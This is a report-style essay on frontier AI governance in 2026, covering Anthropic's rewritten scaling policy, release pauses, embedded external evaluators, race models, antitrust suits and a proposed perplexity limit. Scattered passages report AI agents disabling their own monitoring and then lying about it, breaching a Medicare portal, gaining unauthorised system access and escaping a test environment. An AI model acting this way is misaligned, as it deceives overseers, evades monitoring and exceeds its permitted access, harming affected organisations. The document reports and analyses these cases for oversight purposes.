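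Anthropic changed its promise the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, was a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole document. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

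While some other revisions loosened the rules, Google DeepMind's April 2026 version raised its security standard for models that criminals or others could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall, but finds the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement.

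### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

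Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that a leading company can lead its rivals to act more responsibly. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. A company that has stopped competing has less of this influence.

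The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model (roughly, one that meets the automated-research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its catastrophic risks are under control. Anthropic will then hold back until it matches them.

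Neither commitment applies if a rival is close behind and nobody outside that rival knows how good its safeguards are. A race is most dangerous in this situation, which is fairly close to the normal state of the industry. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If two companies each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence about the other, both can keep their promises indefinitely without slowing down.

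The clauses about rivals also rest on the marginal-risk argument that a company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that four-fifths of the risk would remain if it withdrew, and if all five reason this way, none withdraws. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve the risk assessment if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

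Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company. He still thinks it is better to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. That seems right, though it does little for anyone who had relied on them.

In return for the lost commitment, outsiders get more information. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an automated system that could find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, the company chose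 both the goal and the deadline, and it does not treat its safety goals as hard commitments.

The defence is stronger for a long halt to all development than for a short delay. A company that holds back one model for a month gives up some revenue, but it can keep its researchers and continue studying the model. Anthropic soon showed that a leading developer can do this.

### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

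In autumn 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its automated-research threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

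A few days earlier, METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's older, mid-July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

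Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It must get an outside review of any risk report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, but a delay depends on the two conditions about competitors. Anthropic declared the threshold met while preparing to sell shares, even though the definition left enough room for argument that a company trying to avoid trouble could have kept quiet.

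Anthropic then went further than its policy required. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April it had added a line to its policy confirming that it could pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover.

The pause is good evidence against the view that no company will ever hold back alone. But Anthropic decides when the pause ends, and the pause applies only to releases. The company keeps developing models, since Amodei calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause on releases does little about the danger behind the automated-research threshold, because that danger comes largely from models that a company uses in its own laboratories.

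### The incidents of 2026

Frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes that have not happened, but in 2026 the companies also had to handle actual, smaller failures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

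In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

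OpenAI deserves credit for publishing cases that embarrassed it, which many firms would have kept secret. The Medicare case shows the weakness of leaving disclosure to the company, because the people with the most reason to want prompt news had no say in its timing. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, not breaches with minor effects, so a company could follow its framework closely and still tell the victim three months late.

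In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff noticed a group of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

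Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders. One example proves little, but it suggests that outside scrutiny can improve a company's own checks even before the outsiders read anything.

### Letting evaluators in

External evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo adds that safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Evaluators with access only to the finished model cannot check those procedures.

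The companies also controlled what evaluators could publish. When METR tested an OpenAI model in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about the test, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report began under similar terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

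Anthropic had claimed that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had left examples out of the public version that made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

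On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave them company computers and a place to work. It gave up the right to veto their reports but kept the right to remove confidential information.

Anthropic soon used that right heavily. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. That may be true, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removals and to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check METR's conclusions,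 but they can see how far they have to take them on trust.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
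|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type; a further test of its monitoring is likely |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

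Apollo's terms are the clearest. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

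Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo may not publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So an employee who thinks the company is ignoring a danger may be able to tell an evaluator, but the public might learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

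Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't give evaluators the same access as employees, but calls the four evaluators good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The short terms also limit the programme. Transluce's agreement lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and an evaluator that hopes for a second agreement has some reason to be tactful during the first.

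The company also chooses its outside reviewers. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work resembles an ordinary contractor's. Anthropic's policy forbids its outside reviewers to hold a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the reviewers for risk reports. That makes it harder to pick a friendly reviewer, although the trust and the rule are both Anthropic's own and it could change them.

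### Certifiers with a government licence

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a way to give such checks a legal basis. His paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes a form of co-regulation in which a government would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would write safety standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers regularly.

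Developers could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless or had deceived its certifier. The government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

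The proposal addresses two problems with safety frameworks. Developers could no longer loosen their own rules just before a release, because someone else would have written them. Developers would also have a financial reason to join, which purely voluntary schemes often don't offer. Ball expects private bodies to hire experts more easily and update their standards faster than a government agency could.

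Its main weakness is that developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose three bodies offer the same legal protection, but one requires two months of testing and the others require six. A developer racing its competitors will prefer the first, and the other two will lose customers until they relax their standards. Credit rating agencies were similarly lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere. McEntaggart and colleagues found the same leniency among monitors in other industries.

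Ball's answer is that a certifier could lose its licence. That would end its business, so a certifier that thinks ahead has good reason not to be too lenient. But the government would have to notice the leniency before a disaster exposed it, which would take some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply from outside. The government could reduce shopping for lenient certifiers by assigning each developer a certifier, or by paying all certifiers from a common fund, though developers might then be less willing to join the scheme.

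The protection from lawsuits makes it more important that the certifier is strict. Under the scheme, the public gives up some rights to compensation in exchange for safer models. If the certifier is lenient, the public gets very little in return, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had before the scheme began.

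## Whether competing companies can slow down together

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The disadvantage would have been much smaller if its rivals had stopped too. Companies that want to be careful therefore have good reason to slow down together, although, as in the two-firm example, each also has a reason to cheat.

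### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for any number of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building an AI that works and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

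A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a team minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 0.5, it values a rival's success half as much as its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and their enmity is 1. If the leader chose complete safety, it would score 0.5, and the other team could win by setting its safety level just under 0.7. That team gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would accept the 30% risk of disaster. The leader knows this, so it lowers its own safety level to 0.3, the gap between their capabilities, where its rival can no longer overtake it. The leader still wins, as it would have if both teams had been completely careful, but the chance of disaster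 is now 70%.

With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can stop at a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3 (a 60% chance of a success that the other team values at 0.5), so the other team has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

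Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. The paper's formulas give the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, and the table shows this average when the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
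| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here. A team that lowers its safety level is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases fall from half of the total with two equally matched teams to a fifth with five, so each team has less to lose by cutting corners. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the best safety level for each is the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 1 and five teams, the safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

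Teams are most careful when they don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks, because it will win only if the others are weak too. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

More teams generally mean more risk. But if capability matters more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because at least one of them is likely to be capable enough to win while being careful. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

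### What the model leaves out

These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and extra safety always slows a team down. Real AI companies release new products every few months and share the market, and customers may prefer the more reliable product. But the model may be too optimistic in one way, because it treats every team as suffering the full harm of a disaster. A company would be less careful if part of the damage fell on outsiders instead.

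The most important assumption for an agreement is that teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to a rival that cheats. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race over many rounds, in which safety costs money and slows teams down, and a careless team bears the risk itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

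That last result and Armstrong and colleagues' finding that secrecy makes a race safer can both be right, because they apply to different situations. If no agreement is possible, a team that knows a rival's strength mainly learns how much safety it has to give up. If the firms meet repeatedly, each can use the same knowledge to check that the other is keeping its word. AI companies are closer to the second situation, so publishing more about their progress probably helps if they are trying to slow down, and may do harm if they aren't.

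Competitors who fall behind may be the hardest to keep in an agreement. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Companies may behave differently from participants in a laboratory game, but a company that is losing has an obvious reason to make the same choice.

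Another approach is to make winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to companies that promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. If everyone expects to benefit from the winner's success, its competitors have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries have tried to hold their members to common safety rules after a disaster, with very different results.

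In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt a set of principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. But members reported on their own progress. In the early years the association did not require outside checks of these reports or expel companies that performed badly.

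Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared toxic emissions from plants owned by the programme's members with those from other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the public inventory that the 1986 disclosure law created. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Once the programme began, members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they cut it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and change very little.

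Members may also have had plants that were harder to clean up, so the comparison doesn't prove that the programme made anyone worse. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the programme but had fewer accidents. This fits the idea that self-regulation works best when the industry bears the harm itself, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

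The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident, is usually considered a success. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, regularly inspect and grade every plant. Peer pressure among the members only partly explains its success.

The institute was backed by a powerful regulator. For years it had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

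Financial incentives mattered too. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade can raise a company's premiums. Since 1975, federal law has required every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's liability cover, which gives each company a direct financial interest in how carefully the others operate. Most of these companies were also local monopolies when the institute began, so they could share safety improvements without losing customers.

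The AI industry's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It mainly shares information and writes technical guidance. One of its reports describes how to test whether a model helps novices carry out the steps of a simulated biological attack. Like the nuclear institute, the Forum has a few large members with similar businesses, and an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. But its members compete fiercely, and it lacks the institute's powers and legal backing. It doesn't inspect or grade its members, no federal regulator can close a company based on its findings, and no law makes one member pay for another's accident.

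The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the missing inspection. Amodei has compared such evaluators to bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The nuclear case supports him, since years of private criticism changed little at the Peach Bottom plant until the regulator closed it.

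### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Their bosses followed on 12 September. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Parekh notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) that Huang, whose company sells AI chips, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit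 AI were part of a "conspiracy".

The technology critic Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf has reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown that keeps every company in place can benefit the leader. It is harder to explain this way why companies that were behind also agreed, though agreeing in a social media post commits them to very little.

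### What competitors may agree on

On 18 September, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The four, who live in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, want to represent every other subscriber in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less.

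American antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production, as illegal regardless of the justification. For most other agreements, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts could treat an agreement on AI safety either way, depending on its terms.

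| What the companies do | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to delay a model | Legal |
| Several companies ask Congress to make everyone delay | Generally legal, even if the law they want would reduce competition |
| Several agree on a common way to test models | Usually legal, but a court can examine its effects |
| Several agree not to release a model that fails the common test | Uncertain |
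| Several agree to release nothing better before June | Probably illegal |

Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust law than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that rivals cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A court could apply the same reasoning to an agreement to slow down AI. But it could treat a shared safety test as ordinary standard-setting, which often helps customers by telling them which products are safe.

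Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on cleaner cars, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. If AI companies were allowed to make any agreement they called a safety measure, they might agree to delay an expensive safeguard.

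The subscribers suing the companies do not object to a company slowing down on its own, Huamani reports. They also do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and several chief executives endorsing the same essay in one day is fairly weak evidence of one. Rivals may legally follow one another's example as long as they don't agree to do so. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult when the models kept improving. The suit is still at an early stage, so the companies have no ruling to guide them.

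Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law to begin. They are probably both right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test methods and warn each other about dangerous behaviour now at modest legal risk, but promising to hold back products without permission is much riskier.

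Who gives the permission also matters. The Justice Department can say that it will not prosecute, as federal officials did in 2014 to reassure companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. But customers can still sue, and customers brought the September case. Congress can prevent such suits. In 2015 it passed a law that exempted sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law, which is a fairly close precedent for what Amodei wants. Reassurance from officials may be enough for sharing test methods, but without an exemption from Congress, a joint limit on new models would remain exposed to suits like the one in California.

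### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to a joint slowdown as well as a pause by one company. Parekh summarized the September weekend by saying that Washington and Beijing both passed.

This argument is quite strong against a long halt by one country but fairly weak against a short delay. If American companies are nine months ahead and all stop for three months, Chinese developers will catch up by three months at most, leaving the Americans at least six months ahead. The Chinese developers will gain less if they rely partly on copying American advances, because there will be fewer to copy. If the American companies stop for a year instead, they could end up three months behind.

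A lead also helps only if a company is willing to use some of it for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range of capabilities it knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, while other AI research pushes systems towards its limit. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and makes a developer less willing to stop at the limit.

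*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. A defender of racing can answer that someone will race anyway, and that it is better for a careful country to win. That is reasonable if the winner then uses its lead to be careful, but a government that fears losing its lead may never think the lead is large enough to do so.

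Anthropic has settled on a compromise closer to a short delay than a halt. It paused releases and put off training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). An industry-wide delay would need something all the companies could measure.

### A limit on how capable models become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

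A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. The higher the probabilities it gives to the words that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Companies would promise not to train a model with a perplexity below an agreed number until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

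The measure is useful because it is a single number and has kept tracking progress while models have outgrown many other tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures in reply to OpenAI's. But Kaplan argues that it would make a poor limit by itself.

One problem is that perplexity describes a model only as it is after pretraining, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and completing other tasks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss is another way of expressing perplexity, and for both, lower is better. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version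 of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

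A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model act against its makers' intentions. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), says Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its perplexity gets worse but the model is just as capable. Suppose companies agree that a model's perplexity must not fall below 5, and one company's new model has a perplexity of 4. The company adjusts the model so that one word in every hundred gets a probability of one in a trillion. This raises the perplexity to about 5.2, which the agreement allows, but the model still predicts the other 99 words exactly as well as before.

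Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an even simpler trick in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to words that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this easily. Catching subtler tricks would require auditors who can read the company's training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, a company might have a legitimate reason for a change that happens to make its perplexity worse.

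Larsen and colleagues also worry that models could improve very quickly once the limit rose or a company broke it, undoing much of the delay. This could happen because companies would keep discovering better training methods during the slowdown without being allowed to use them fully. Someone could also steal these discoveries and give them to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a delay gives safety research more time and the companies could correct a flawed rule later, though they would prefer it to restrict the search for better training methods as well.

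Kaplan proposes tracking three measures alongside perplexity: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the companies would check the figures. These measures cover more of the danger but are harder to define, and Anthropic has already revised its definition of a speedup in AI research more than once. Each company also has some reason to favour the measure that would restrict its own next model least.

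The larger gap is enforcement. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Larsen and colleagues' support depends on a reasonable third party deciding disputes, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

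## The claim that regulating AI is anti-science

If companies can't agree on who would enforce a limit, a government could enforce one by law. Opponents of such laws have long argued that regulation would hold back science, though few use the word "anti-science". They more often call supporters of regulation Luddites, after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, or accuse them of hysteria and science fiction. These labels conflate several arguments, some much better than others.

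### Where the label came from

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made an early version of this argument in *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), where he called fears of uncontrollable machines "overblown". He was replying to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed that scientists give up research that might lead to machines more capable than people. McGinnis traced Joy's fear to the Romantic era and Frankenstein's monster, a symbol of the idea that all scientific progress is destructive.

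McGinnis's main argument does not rely on the monster. He argued that evolution made animals put their own welfare first, but AI is not a direct product of evolution, so it need not seek power. He also argued that a ban would fail, because governments want the military advantages of AI and inspectors cannot find research that "can be done in a garage". Careful countries that stopped would leave AI development to "the worst nations on earth". McGinnis wanted the US government to fund research into harmless AI instead, with panels of experts choosing the projects, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) do for medicine.

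Frontier models can't be built in a garage now. They require data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, although anyone can still modify a model whose weights are public. McGinnis also granted that a machine might be indifferent to people, but thought indifference "much more easily cured" than malice. AI companies have since spent heavily on trying to cure it, and they still disclosed more than twenty cases of misbehaving agents in 2026. McGinnis took the danger seriously enough to want public money spent on addressing it. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* later repeated his case and added that America should give green cards to foreign doctoral students in computer science.

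Other writers of the period wanted binding rules, and people could argue for or against such rules without being hostile to science. Richard Posner, a federal judge, suggested that a federal board review dangerous scientific projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Critics mostly replied that this was impractical, since no clear line separates dangerous AI research from the rest. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought ethical concern was too scarce to waste on unlikely futures.

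The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, turned the argument into an insult by giving an annual Luddite Award for the worst opposition to technology. When it announced ten nominees, ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites had given up sledgehammers for something more powerful, "bad ideas". The nominees included people who warned of an AI apocalypse, but also states that limited automatic licence plate readers.

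AI "alarmists" won the Luddite Award from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that both were pioneers of science and technology, but accused them of "feverish hand-wringing" that could weaken support for AI research.

That prediction was wrong. Musk had helped found OpenAI ten days before ITIF announced the nominees, partly because he feared what others might build, and investment in AI then grew enormously. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* calls the awards "dumb". It recalls that ITIF gave the previous year's awards to states that had stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers, so ITIF had defended Musk's business a year before it attacked his opinions.

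The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that letting people die for lack of AI is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). The manifesto also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among its enemy ideas. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that this passage damaged his case. Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI companies, still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a conversation about it between the firm's founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

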